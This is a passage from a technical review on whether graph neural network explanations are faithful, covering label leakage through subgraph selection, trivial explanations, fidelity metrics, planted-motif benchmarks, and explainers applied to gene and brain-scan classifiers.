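Strict selection would stop these leaks, but the selector still takes the whole graph as input. Azzolin and colleagues show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that the selector can compute the answer and pass it to the classifier through the choice of subgraph.

In their example, the model must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node with no edges. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to recognise violet or green. This model is always right, but its explanations never include the red and blue nodes that determine the answer. Swapping green and violet in both parts of the model would reverse the explanations without changing any prediction.

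Azzolin and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind can achieve the lowest possible loss for five self-explainable designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. The proof assumes that the selectors make all-or-nothing choices and that every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class.

Brain graphs always contain such nodes, because every scan divided with the same atlas has the same regions. A selector could return a visual region for autistic people and a cerebellar region for everyone else. The classifier could identify the region from its features, because a region's correlation with itself is always 1 and the position of that 1 in the feature list shows which region it is. A neuroscientist might also find both regions plausible. Azzolin and colleagues didn't study brain graphs, so we don't know whether this happens in practice.

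The usual sufficiency score, Fid−, can miss the problem. If we isolate the green node and run the whole model again, the selector finds no red or blue nodes and returns the green node, so the prediction stays the same. Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose the extension sufficiency test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the original graph, and rejects the explanation if any addition changes the prediction. Here, adding back the violet node and the blue nodes, but not the red ones, would change it.

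They found arbitrary explanations after ordinary training, but not in every model:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, red and blue nodes | 98.9% | 87% | Green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, handwritten digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| GSAT, handwritten digits | 94.7% | 2% | The digit |
| SMGNN, film reviews | 83.0% | 4% | Emotional words |
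| GSAT, film reviews | 84.0% | 0% | The whole graph |

The last row shows that EST, like Fid−, always accepts the whole graph as an explanation. Distribution shift can also make EST reject a faithful explanation, a drawback that Azzolin and colleagues accept in order to catch more unfaithful ones. They chose training settings that favoured small explanations, so the problem may be less common under other settings. When they trained models to give arbitrary explanations, some existing faithfulness tests rejected almost none of those explanations on the red and blue task, while EST rejected about half.

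### Trivial explanations

A selector that returns only relevant parts can still leave out most of what matters. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the whole graph. They prove that several popular training losses are lowest exactly when every explanation is trivial. The proof assumes all-or-nothing selection, perfect accuracy, and a classifier that gives the true label to any graph it receives. The last assumption rules out signalling with green and violet nodes.

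They also prove that a trivial explanation can have a faithfulness of zero. Their measure combines sufficiency and necessity:

sufficiency = e^(−p), where p is the chance that changing the rest of the graph changes the prediction,

necessity = 1 − e^(−q), where q is the chance that changing the explanation changes the prediction.

Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if either of them is zero.

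Suppose a classifier answers yes if a graph has at least one edge, and the input is a triangle. Any single edge is a trivial explanation. As long as we keep that edge, the answer stays yes, so p is 0 and sufficiency is 1. But if we delete it, the other two edges still give a yes, so q is 0 and necessity is 0. If the test always deletes the whole explanation, the scores are:

| Explanation | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
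|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two edges | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three edges | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The single edge scores zero only because the other edges act as backups, and Fid+ has the same problem. The size penalty is another problem because it influences which part of the graph the explanation shows. If a community of eight regions and a community of twelve each suffice for a diagnosis, the penalty favours the smaller one, even if the classifier responds equally strongly to both.

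Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish between models. Suppose a second classifier outputs yes only if every node has at least one neighbour. Both this classifier and the one above output yes for the triangle, and any single edge is a trivial explanation for both. If we add a fourth node with no edges, the first classifier still outputs yes, but the second outputs no. Collecting explanations from many graphs wouldn't help, because Azzolin and colleagues show that the two classifiers have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree.

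### Comparisons with random subgraphs

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already compared these models' explanations with random subgraphs of the same size and found that the models often fail ordinary faithfulness tests. One of the models, GISST, selects edges and features under a size penalty. The others, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare the input with prototypes (learned examples of typical patterns) and then trace the match back to a subgraph.

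These are four of their results. The molecules are labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Fid−, explanation / random | Fid+, explanation / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, molecules | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| GISST, molecules | 0.87 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| PIGNN+T, synthetic patterns | 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
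| PIGNN+P, synthetic patterns | 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |

A good explanation has a low Fid− and a high Fid+. On molecules, PIGNN+P's explanations beat random subgraphs on both scores. On the synthetic patterns, its predictions were perfect, but removing its explanations hardly ever changed them, while removing a random subgraph changed them half the time.

The explanations beat random subgraphs on sufficiency (Fid−) in 11 of the 14 scored combinations of model and dataset, but on necessity (Fid+) in only 7. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. We would expect the explanations to do better on sufficiency than on necessity if training favours small sufficient subgraphs.

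Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype model's explanation may be faithful to its prototypes but lose accuracy when the model converts it into nodes and edges. The prototypes may also be unreliable guides to the model's predictions. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, removed the prototypes that ProtGNN and a similar model weighted most heavily for a class, and report that these prototypes did not explain the models' predictions for that class. Liu and colleagues were proposing a competing model, so independent confirmation would be useful.

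A recent brain classifier also depends on a conversion from prototypes to regions. *PIME* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts a diagnosis from a scan's similarity to learned prototypes, using 14 of them for a two-class task. After training, a tree search like SubgraphX's looks for a small set of important regions that stays close to the predicted prototype. The sub-network explanation is therefore post hoc, even though the prototypes are built into the model.

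The evidence for these explanations is mostly that they are stable. Doubling the number of prototypes left nine of the ten reported regions unchanged. PIME reports this as a Jaccard similarity of 90%, but Jaccard similarity divides the shared regions by all regions on either list, which gives 9/11, or 82%. Explanations for 75 people were 80% similar across two atlases, compared with 30% and 60% for two earlier models. This is encouraging, but explanations that reflect only prominent regions could be just as stable.

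### Running the model on its own explanation

If a selected subgraph contains everything the model needs, running the whole model on that subgraph should select the same edges again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine why it often doesn't in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The selector scores edges using node values computed by message passing. The first explanation weakens or removes some edges, which changes those values and therefore the scores, even though the model's weights stay the same.

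The changes are uneven across edges. In synthetic graphs where a known pattern determines the label, edges in the pattern kept almost the same scores, while the scores of some other edges changed a great deal. Tai and colleagues saw this in four models with different designs. They hypothesize that training attaches a strong signal to the edges the model needs, and that many other edges get their scores from whatever surrounds them.

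A size penalty that is too large weakens this distinction. SMGNN's accuracy was about 95% to 97% under mild penalties, but fell to 93% at β = 0.5 and 81% at β = 1. At the same time, the scores of edges in the pattern became more sensitive to changes around them.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to correct the scores:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · change) · old score),

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that goes from 0.9 to 0.3 on the second run gets a new score of 0.36, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and now ranks higher. This brought explanations closer to the known patterns in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points on their ranking measure. The effect on Fid− was mixed. For one attention-based model, it worsened from 0.4% to 1.2% on molecules that may cause mutations. Explanations can therefore look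 more like the expected answer without becoming more faithful.

Consistency also can't rule out an arbitrary explanation. In the earlier example, the model selects the green node again when run on that node alone.

### What a design can guarantee

If the selector deletes all unselected regions, edges and features from the raw input before any message passing, the classifier can't use them. But that guarantee covers only the classifier, because the selector may have used the deleted parts to decide what to keep.

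Azzolin and colleagues identify a stronger guarantee for tasks that ask whether a graph contains a particular pattern. When it does, a trivial explanation remains sufficient no matter which other parts of the graph we add back. For example, Lanciano and colleagues' rule classifies a child as probably autistic if the child's brain network has more than 62 of 105 possible edges. If a child has 80 of those edges, any 63 are enough, and adding others can't change the classification. But none of the 63 is necessary, since the child has 17 more.

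This doesn't hold for a classifier that averages. Suppose it predicts autism when a scan's mean connectivity is above 0.5, and three regions have values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The first region alone is enough for an autism prediction, but adding the other two lowers the mean to 0.43 and reverses it. Azzolin and colleagues propose handling information that isn't a pattern, such as this mean, in a separate, transparent part of the model. For the red and blue nodes, that part could be a rule that subtracts one count from the other, which would be both the calculation and the explanation.

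For brain graphs, researchers could also use only the training scans to choose one set of regions for everyone, then delete all other regions before training the final classifier. The selection would be identical for every person, so it couldn't reveal anyone's diagnosis. IBGNN's shared mask comes close to this, but it uses soft scores and leaves region values in the messages. With strict deletion and ordinary correlations, a classifier that kept 12 regions would receive only the 66 correlations between them. (Partial correlations would still carry information about the deleted regions, because calculating them involves those regions.) Researchers would then know that the classifier did not directly use the other 104 regions' signals, but they would still have to find out which of the 66 correlations it used.

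## What does recovering a planted ground truth prove?

To check an explainer against a known answer, researchers have to build the test case. They can create synthetic data in which a planted pattern determines the label, train a classifier on it, and see whether the explainer finds the pattern. They can also explain a classifier whose decision rule they already know.

A planted pattern is a property of the data, and a model trained on those data may use all of it, part of it, or something else that accompanies it. *BAGEL* warns that it isn't always clear whether a model used the ground truth at all. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a trained model's true explanation to asking the model what it was thinking, and calls this impossible. If the rule a model follows is known, matching that rule is much more direct evidence of an explanation's faithfulness than recovering a planted pattern is.

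### Houses and cycles

Ying and colleagues introduced the standard benchmark together with GNNExplainer. They generated random base graphs and attached small motifs to them. The usual motif is a house of five nodes and six edges, drawn as a square with a triangle on top. A node's label in their version depends on its position in the motif, while versions that classify whole graphs label each graph by the motif it contains.

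Amato and colleagues used this design to test GECo. Their dataset ba_house_cycle has 1,000 base graphs of 25 nodes, half with a house motif attached and half with a six-node cycle. The base graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours, which creates hubs. They scored each explanation by its Jaccard similarity to the motif (the number of nodes the two share divided by the number of nodes in either).

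### Problems with the answer key

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that benchmarks with a planted ground truth can grade explainers unfairly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls they found.

Recovering a planted motif does not prove that the classifier uses all of it, because the motif may contain redundant evidence. A house contains a triangle and a square, while a six-node cycle contains neither. If the base graphs also contain neither, a classifier can recognise a house from the triangle alone or the square alone. For a model that uses only the triangle, a faithful explanation has an overlap of 3/5 = 0.6 with the planted house. An explainer that returns the whole house scores 1, although two of the five nodes are irrelevant to the model.

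Another pitfall is the bias term, a constant that the model adds to its output. Because of this term, a model could predict "cycle" by default and "house" only when it detects evidence of one. It would classify every graph correctly without detecting cycles, so a faithful explanation of the model would not identify the cycle.

Trivial baselines can also recover a planted motif. If the motif always consists of a node's nearest neighbours, a method that returns them will find it without using the model. Chaszczewicz cites a 2022 benchmark, GraphFramEx, in which simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic datasets.

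Finally, the model may be too weak to have learned the pattern, or its architecture may be unable to use it. For example, message passing cannot distinguish a six-node cycle from two separate triangles if all nodes start with the same features. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so every node ends up with the same values. Failing to highlight the cycle in such a model is therefore not an error in the explainer.

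Faber and colleagues still recommend planted ground truth over deletion tests, which have their own problems with backups and distribution shift. They designed three new benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls, and none of the explainers they tested did well on all three.

### ShapeGGen

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) tried to build these lessons into ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs. The team includes all three people who wrote *Probing GNN Explainers*. Users can vary the size of the graphs, the distribution of node degrees, the size of the motif, whether neighbouring nodes tend to be alike, and how many node features carry information about the label. This variety makes it harder for an explainer to succeed only because it suits one kind of graph. An accompanying library, GraphXAI, adds real molecules, eight explainers and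 random baselines.

To handle redundant evidence, they changed the grading so that an explainer's score is its best overlap with any one of a graph's valid explanations. In MUTAG, for example, they count a carbon ring with either of two chemical groups as a valid reason to call a molecule mutagenic. Suppose a molecule has two valid explanations of three atoms each, with no atoms in common. An explainer that returns one of them scores 1 instead of the 0.5 it would score against all six atoms. But it also scores 1 if the model uses only the other three atoms.

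Agarwal and colleagues say that ShapeGGen also avoids weak models and trivial explanations. A generator can make the intended pattern easy to learn and hard to guess, but it can't guarantee what a particular model learns. They acknowledge the general problem that a trained model may rely on an entirely different rationale from the planted one.

Their results show why overlap and faithfulness should be measured separately. On the synthetic graphs, SubgraphX did best on both on average, but GradCAM came second on overlap and the plain gradient came second on faithfulness. Faithfulness was measured by how little the model's output probabilities change when it receives only the explanation. The explainers were much less faithful when the motif was a house instead of a triangle. Some of that difference may come from the test, which kept the top 25% of nodes, edges or features regardless of the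 motif's size.

Explainers rank differently on different benchmarks. Chaszczewicz notes that SubgraphX led on ShapeGGen's graphs but gradient-based methods led on the real datasets in the same study. GraphFramEx produced a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but when its developers tried a new dataset, the best explainer was not one the tree recommended for any metric.

### High fidelity and low overlap

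On ba_house_cycle, GECo had almost perfect deletion and isolation scores but overlapped much less with the motifs. Amato and colleagues averaged these results over 100 random divisions of the data into training and test graphs:

| Explainer | Fid+ | Fid− | Characterization score | Overlap with motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECo | 0.929 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.305 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.478 | 0.257 | 0.579 | 0.190 |
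| TAGE | 0.426 | 0.269 | 0.533 | 0.132 |
| Random nodes | 0.411 | 0.410 | 0.477 | 0.145 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.270 | 0.436 | 0.360 | 0.089 |
| PGExplainer | 0.217 | 0.459 | 0.292 | 0.213 |
| SubgraphX | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.270 | 0.269 |

The random baseline includes each node with probability one half. An explanation that included every node would have an overlap of 5/30 for house graphs and 6/31 for cycle graphs, or about 0.18 on average, which is higher than the overlap for TAGE or PGMExplainer.

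GECo comes first in every column, but the order of the other explainers changes between columns. SubgraphX has the lowest characterization score and the second-highest overlap. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between the last two columns is only 0.07. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that its necessity and sufficiency scores had a high positive correlation with ground-truth scores on three other datasets, and concluded that they could replace ground-truth scores when no ground truth is available. The results for ba_house_cycle suggest that this conclusion doesn't hold in general.

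Redundant evidence can't fully explain GECo's low overlap. If GECo had returned just the triangle or the square for house graphs, the overlap for those graphs would have been 0.6 or 0.8. An overlap of 0.31 could mean that GECo returned the whole house plus 11 other nodes, which is more than half of the graph, or a smaller set that included only part of the house.

The Fid+ of 0.929 is more revealing, because the correct motif would score only about 0.5. Removing the house from a house graph or the cycle from a cycle graph leaves the same kind of random base graph, so the classifier cannot tell which type of graph the remainder came from. Suppose it labels a share p of these remainders "cycle". If it was accurate on the complete graphs, its prediction changes for a share p of the house graphs and 1 − p of the cycle graphs, which average to one half for any p.

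GECo's explanations therefore can't consist only of the motifs. The parts of the input they leave out must differ between the two classes and must usually look like the opposite class.

The classifier could have learned a shortcut that would produce this result. The house and the cycle both have six edges, but the cycle has one more node. If each base graph is a tree with 24 edges and one edge attaches the motif, both kinds of graph have 31 edges. House graphs then have an average degree of 62/30 = 2.07, and cycle graphs have an average degree of 62/31 = 2.00. A rule based on average degree would classify every graph correctly without recognising either motif. The GNN received each node's degree as its only feature and averaged over nodes before predicting, so it might have learned a similar rule.

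GECo keeps the communities with the highest outputs for the predicted class. If the model responded to density, GECo would keep the denser communities of a house graph and leave a sparse remainder that looked like a cycle graph. In a cycle graph, it would do the reverse. Fid+ would be high and Fid− would be low. The explanations would have little to do with the motifs, but they might still be faithful to the model.

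This is only a hypothesis, but the other two-class datasets are broadly consistent with it. Some of them use base graphs with edges placed uniformly at random, so the total number of edges varies and average degree is a less reliable shortcut.

| Base graph and motifs | Fid+ | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| With hubs, house or cycle | 0.929 | 0.305 |
| Uniformly random, house or cycle | 0.791 | 0.391 |
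| Uniformly random, cycle or wheel | 0.866 | 0.407 |
| With hubs, cycle or wheel | 0.607 | 0.553 |

The dataset with the highest overlap has the Fid+ closest to 0.5, as we would expect if GECo's explanations were closer to the motifs. But the wheel is also much denser than the cycle, so a model that used density might rely on the wheel itself.

Low overlap between an explanation and the planted ground truth can mean that the explainer missed the features the GNN uses, or that the GNN uses features other than the planted ones. Amato and colleagues write that planted ground truth can distinguish these possibilities, but low overlap alone can't. Researchers would have to test the model separately, for example by replacing the planted house with a cycle in the same base graph and checking whether the prediction changes. They could also replace the house with just a triangle, or add nodes to equalise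 the average degrees. If the prediction depended on average degree, the house would be the wrong ground truth for that model.

Overlap was lower still on molecules, at 0.236 for recognising benzene rings. This is partly because the scoring gives any molecule without a ring an overlap of zero. If half of the molecules had no ring, even a perfect explainer would average only 0.5. On molecules labelled by whether they contain both fluoride and a carbonyl group, GECo's overlap was 0.038, below PGExplainer (0.058), TAGE (0.046) and GNNExplainer (0.039), although Amato and colleagues say GECo's is always the highest. The random baseline scored 0.034.

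### Motifs that are already communities

The benchmark also gives a community-based explainer an advantage. Suppose one edge attaches a house to a tree with 24 edges, as before. The house has six internal edges and only one to the rest of the graph, so it is very nearly a community already. By the merging rule given earlier, joining it to a neighbouring community through that one edge raises modularity only if

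1 > 13 · d / 62,

where 13 is the total degree of the house's nodes and d is the total degree of the other community. This requires d to be 4 or less. A larger community would normally stay separate, and the house would appear on GECo's list of candidates before the model had scored anything.

If GECo found six communities and one was the house, a community chosen at random would be the house one time in six, while five nodes chosen at random from the 30 would be the house one time in 142,506. If GECo kept the house and two other five-node communities, the overlap would be 5/15 = 0.33, close to its actual score, so the low overlap is compatible with the house being among the communities it found.

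A baseline that selects communities at random would show how much of GECo's success comes from this advantage. It should keep as many communities as GECo does, since larger explanations tend to score better on Fid+ and Fid−.

The graphs could also be made harder to exploit. Researchers could build a base graph from five communities and place one node of the house in each. The house's six edges would then all run between communities, and GECo would delete them when it ran the communities in isolation. A benchmark made only of such graphs would be unfair to GECo, so it would be better to include both this arrangement and the original one, and report the results separately. In a third arrangement, every graph could contain several equally dense houses, with a node feature marking the one that determines the label. An explainer would then have to use the model to choose among them. In all three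 arrangements, the classes should have the same numbers of nodes and edges and similar degrees, so that the model can't use density as a shortcut.

### Four explainers on the same models

Higgins and colleagues planted signals in the values of nodes rather than in the graph's shape. All graphs in a given test had the same edges, and each node had one value, like the activity of one gene. Most nodes' values were noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true nodes' values shifted up in one class and down in the other.

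In the hub test, a central node shifted by 0.8 and its neighbours by 2.0. In the pathway test, the label depended on the average of five connected nodes out of 12. In the cascade test, it depended on five nodes in a chain, with weights that increased from 0.5 to 1.5. The team trained GNNs on 300 graphs for each test, reached perfect test accuracy, and applied four explainers to 20 held-out graphs. These are the shares of absolute importance that fell on the true nodes:

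| Signal | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

All four explainers explained the same model in each test, so the differences within a row come from the explainers. But these differences don't show which one was most faithful.

In the pathway and cascade tests, dividing importance equally among all nodes would put 5/12 of it (0.42) on the true ones. The gradient and GNNExplainer did only slightly better. Some of the other measures were too easy to be informative. For example, Higgins and colleagues report how often the top five nodes include at least one true node, but five nodes chosen at random would do so 97% of the time in these two tests.

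Integrated Gradients and LRP may succeed largely because they multiply by the input's values, which are much larger at the true nodes than at the others. In a ten-node graph where the hub has four neighbours, the true nodes have a total absolute value of about 0.8 + 4 · 2.0 = 8.8, compared with about 1.2 for the other five nodes. A method that reported each node's absolute value, without using a model, would therefore put 88% of the importance on the true nodes, compared with 93% for Integrated Gradients.

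Redundancy affects these tests too. With a shift of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, one of the hub's neighbours is enough to identify the class almost perfectly. A GNN could therefore reach perfect accuracy while relying mainly on a few of the true nodes. Higgins and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer may recover a subset that preserves the prediction without capturing every contributor. That explanation would be reasonable for a model that relies on such a subset, but it would still lose marks on the benchmark.

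The results also seem to depend on the trained model. In a separate comparison of LRP versions, the version used above put 0.89 of its importance on the true nodes for pathways and 0.87 for cascades, compared with the earlier 0.72 and 0.77. The two comparisons probably used separately trained models, because accuracy on a simpler single-node test was 100% in one and 80% in the other. LRP's difference of 0.17 on pathways is large next to the 0.27 between Integrated Gradients and the gradient on the same task. Repeating each test with many trained models would show which differences are reliable.

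### The breast cancer network

Higgins and colleagues then explained their breast cancer classifier, which distinguishes tumours from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on validation data. They had no planted ground truth here, so they examined four genes known to be important in cancer (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC) and their direct neighbours in the protein network.

The two main measures were the enrichment ratio and the AUC. The enrichment ratio divides the average importance inside a gene's neighbourhood by the average outside it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen gene from inside the neighbourhood scores higher than one from outside, so random scores would give about 0.5.

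| Explainer | Enrichment ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Gradient | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| LRP | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

Integrated Gradients has the highest enrichment and the lowest AUC. This can happen when a few genes score very high and most score very low. For example, if one of ten genes in a neighbourhood scores 100, the other nine score 0, and every gene outside scores 1, the enrichment ratio is 10 but the AUC is 0.1. Higgins and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between local enrichment and global ranking. Still, an AUC below 0.5 means that a typical gene near the known cancer genes ranked below a typical gene elsewhere.

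The explanations also differ in the biology they highlight. The top 100 candidate hubs from Integrated Gradients were mainly associated with protein production, those from the gradient with communication between nerve cells, and those from LRP with metabolism and detoxification. A researcher using only one explainer could have reached any of these three accounts of the same classifier.

To reduce the disagreement, the team combined the explainers' rankings. They also scored each gene by comparing the average importance one and two steps away from it with the average three or more steps away. With tuned weights, this combined score ranked TP53 fifth among about 11,000 genes, up from 79th with Integrated Gradients alone. But they based the score on a pattern they had seen around four genes, then evaluated it on the same four. A fairer test would hold back some known cancer genes until the scoring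 rule was final.

The combined score doesn't clearly solve the problem of node degree either. Higgins and colleagues say it greatly reduces the bias toward well-connected genes, because degree explains only 2.3% of its variance, compared with about 20% for Integrated Gradients. But its rank correlation with degree is 0.79 with tuned weights, higher than the 0.72 for Integrated Gradients. A few extremely large scores can make the explained variance small even when the ranking follows degree closely.

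They also subtracted the part of each score that degree predicted in a linear model and ranked the genes again. TP53 stayed fifth under the combined score, while BRCA1 fell from 900th to 2,037th under Integrated Gradients. TP53's unchanged rank is weak evidence that its position doesn't depend on degree, since a linear model that explains 2.3% of the variance can remove very little. Comparing TP53 with genes with about as many neighbours would be more convincing.

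Higgins and colleagues call for degree-matched controls of this kind, tests of how much the explanations change with the model, and independent biological validation before anyone draws conclusions about mechanisms.

### Explaining a rule that researchers already know

Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, tested their explainer on a classifier with a known rule, using the same children's brain graphs as Lanciano and colleagues. The classifier counts each child's edges within two contrast subgraphs, one set of regions with more edges among autistic children and one with more among controls. It then predicts the class from which side of a straight line the two counts fall on, so no other edge can affect the prediction. Its accuracy on the training data is 78%.

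Their explainer searches for a counterfactual, here the fewest edge changes that reverse the prediction, in two phases:

1. Add or remove edges at random, five at a time, until the prediction changes.
2. Undo these changes a few at a time, keeping each reversal that leaves the new prediction in place.

The changes that remain are the explanation. If the search added an edge, the absence of that edge mattered to the original prediction. A second version of the search also uses other children's scans and favours edges that differ between the groups.

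Because the rule is known, Abrate and Bonchi could calculate an optimal counterfactual geometrically and compare it with the one the explainer found. The two differed by 1.83 edges on average. The median counterfactual for this kind of classifier changed nine edges, so the error is small but not negligible. The most similar real brain graph in the other class was typically about 1,000 edges away.

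Their optimum isn't always the smallest change, however. It minimizes the straight-line distance to the boundary, but the number of edited edges is the sum of the changes in the two counts. Suppose the model predicts autism when 2y − x is above 0, where y and x are the counts, and 2y − x is 10 for one child. The shortest straight line to the boundary lowers y by 4 and raises x by 2, which takes six edits. Lowering y by 5 also reaches the boundary and takes only five.

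In a second test, they counted how often each region's edges appeared in counterfactuals across all the children. The regions with the highest counts were those in the classifier's two sets. This is good evidence that the explainer finds the regions a model uses, at least for simple rules. The second phase of the search helps because it can undo any change to an unused edge without affecting the prediction.

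The scores within each set are harder to interpret. The rule gives every edge in a set the same weight, but the explainer can remove an edge only from children who have it. An edge found in 80% of children can be removed from four times as many children as one found in 20%. So the ranking of the regions that the model uses can still depend partly on how common their edges are in the data.

The test also can't fully distinguish a method that finds the regions the classifier relies on from one that finds regions where the two groups differ, because the classifier relies on the regions that differ most. A method that ignored the classifier and compared the groups directly would find many of the same regions. This is less of a concern for the version of the search that has no access to other scans.

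Abrate and Bonchi provide some further evidence by explaining three classifiers trained on scans of the same children. The explanations emphasised deep grey matter for the classifier based on edge counts, the frontal lobe for the one based on an autoencoder, and the cerebellum for the one based on Graph2Vec, a method that turns graphs into lists of numbers. Since the scans and labels were the same, these differences can't come from the data alone.

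### How far each success carries

A stronger test for brain graphs would use regions that have no special role in the data. Researchers could choose 12 of the 116 regions at random and write a rule that counts the edges among them. An explainer unaffected by the rule would have about 1.2 of these regions in its top 12 by chance. Repeating this with many random sets would show whether the explainer favours hubs, or regions that differ between autistic people and controls, even when the model doesn't use them. Adding a second set of regions that matters only in combination with the first would test whether the explainer can detect interactions.

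Researchers could test explainers designed for GNNs by setting a GNN's weights by hand so that it follows the rule. Success on this network would be evidence that the explainer works. But a trained network might behave in more complicated ways, so the explainer could still give an unfaithful explanation of a trained autism classifier.

The conclusions we can draw depend on which part of the test researchers have verified:

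| Successful result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The explainer finds a planted pattern | It can locate this kind of pattern in this kind of data |
| It finds the pattern, and swapping the pattern changes the prediction | It probably found something the model uses |
| It also beats baselines based on degree, input size and random communities | Its success probably doesn't come from the input's structure alone |
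| It finds a known rule that uses randomly chosen regions | It can describe models of this kind faithfully |

An explainer that misses a planted pattern may still be working correctly if the model doesn't use that pattern. Missing part of a known rule is more serious, unless that part has no effect on the prediction being explained. For example, a rule might give a positive answer if either of two communities is active. When only one is active in a particular scan, leaving out the other is correct.

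## What have checks on brain classifiers found?

Nobody knows the decision rule of a neural network trained on real brain scans, so researchers have to check its explanations indirectly. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 studies. Of these, 26 did not validate their explanations, 31 validated them only qualitatively, and 18 made a quantitative comparison. The review excluded papers whose explanations "could not be reasonably interpreted", so it may over-represent studies with sensible-looking explanations.

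A common qualitative check is whether an explanation agrees with earlier research on the condition, but a wrong explanation would often pass too. Suppose earlier studies have linked a third of all brain regions to autism. An explainer that picked five regions at random would include at least one of them 87% of the time. If a faithful explainer did so 95% of the time, a match should raise our confidence that an explanation is faithful from 50% to only 52%.

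### Published findings as the answer key

Etemadyrad, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks*, go further and train a model's explanations to agree with the literature. Their training loss includes a penalty that grows with the distance between the model's explanation and a published set of regions or edges. They then score the explanations partly by the same distance, so a better score shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that the published regions matter. The penalty acts on the model's gradients, so the model may come to rely more on those regions, but only because the researchers trained it to.

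The answer keys are also a poor fit for the models. For age, Etemadyrad and colleagues took regions from a study of anatomical connections in 95 people aged 19 to 85. They used these regions to check explanations of a model that uses functional connectivity to separate people aged 22 to 29 from people aged 29 to 35. Changes over six decades may not be visible between these two groups, and a change in anatomical connections may not change how strongly two regions' activity correlates. For autism, the key is the ten edges that contributed most in an earlier classification study, so the check compares one model's explanation with another's.

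### Faithful maps that look less like known brain activity

*Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) compared nine explainers on the same models, testing whether their maps match known brain activity, are faithful, and change when training is undone.

Thomas and colleagues trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to classify what a person was doing or feeling from a map of brain activity during one trial of an experiment. They trained it ten times on each of three datasets and tested it on people whose data were not used in training. In the first dataset, 58 people felt a hot or warm stimulus, or looked at photographs of an ex-partner or a friend. In the second, 44 people moved a hand, a foot or the tongue. In the third, 44 people did a memory task with pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools. Average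 accuracy was 89.3% for two states (heat and rejection), 96.2% for five movements, and 77.8% for four kinds of picture.

To measure the match with known activity, they used two reference maps. One came from a general linear model, the standard analysis in the field, which tests each voxel separately for higher activity in one state than in the others. The other came from NeuroQuery, a program that uses 13,459 published papers to predict where a mental state should produce activity. They scored similarity by mutual information, which detects nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones.

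To measure faithfulness, the researchers set the highest-scoring voxels to zero, up to half of the brain, and counted how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. They also ran the tests that Adebayo and colleagues had developed for photographs, which randomise a network's weights or its training labels. The networks trained on shuffled labels memorised 76% to 95% of their training data, but their accuracy on new data was at most slightly above chance, and sometimes below it.

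| Explainers | Match known activity | Faithful | Change with random weights and shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient times input | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No | No |

(DeepLift compares the network's response to a scan with its response to a reference input. DeepLift SHAP averages this over many real scans as references, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the scan. A "no" means that an explainer did worse than the better ones, not that it failed outright.)

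No explainer was both faithful and a good match for known activity. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Neighbouring voxels carry much the same information, so a network can classify using only some of them, and a faithful map shows only those. The general linear model tests each voxel separately, so it finds all the voxels that carry the information. When people looked at faces, for example, most explainers highlighted the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces. The general linear model also found activity in parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, which appeared mainly in the gradient-based maps.

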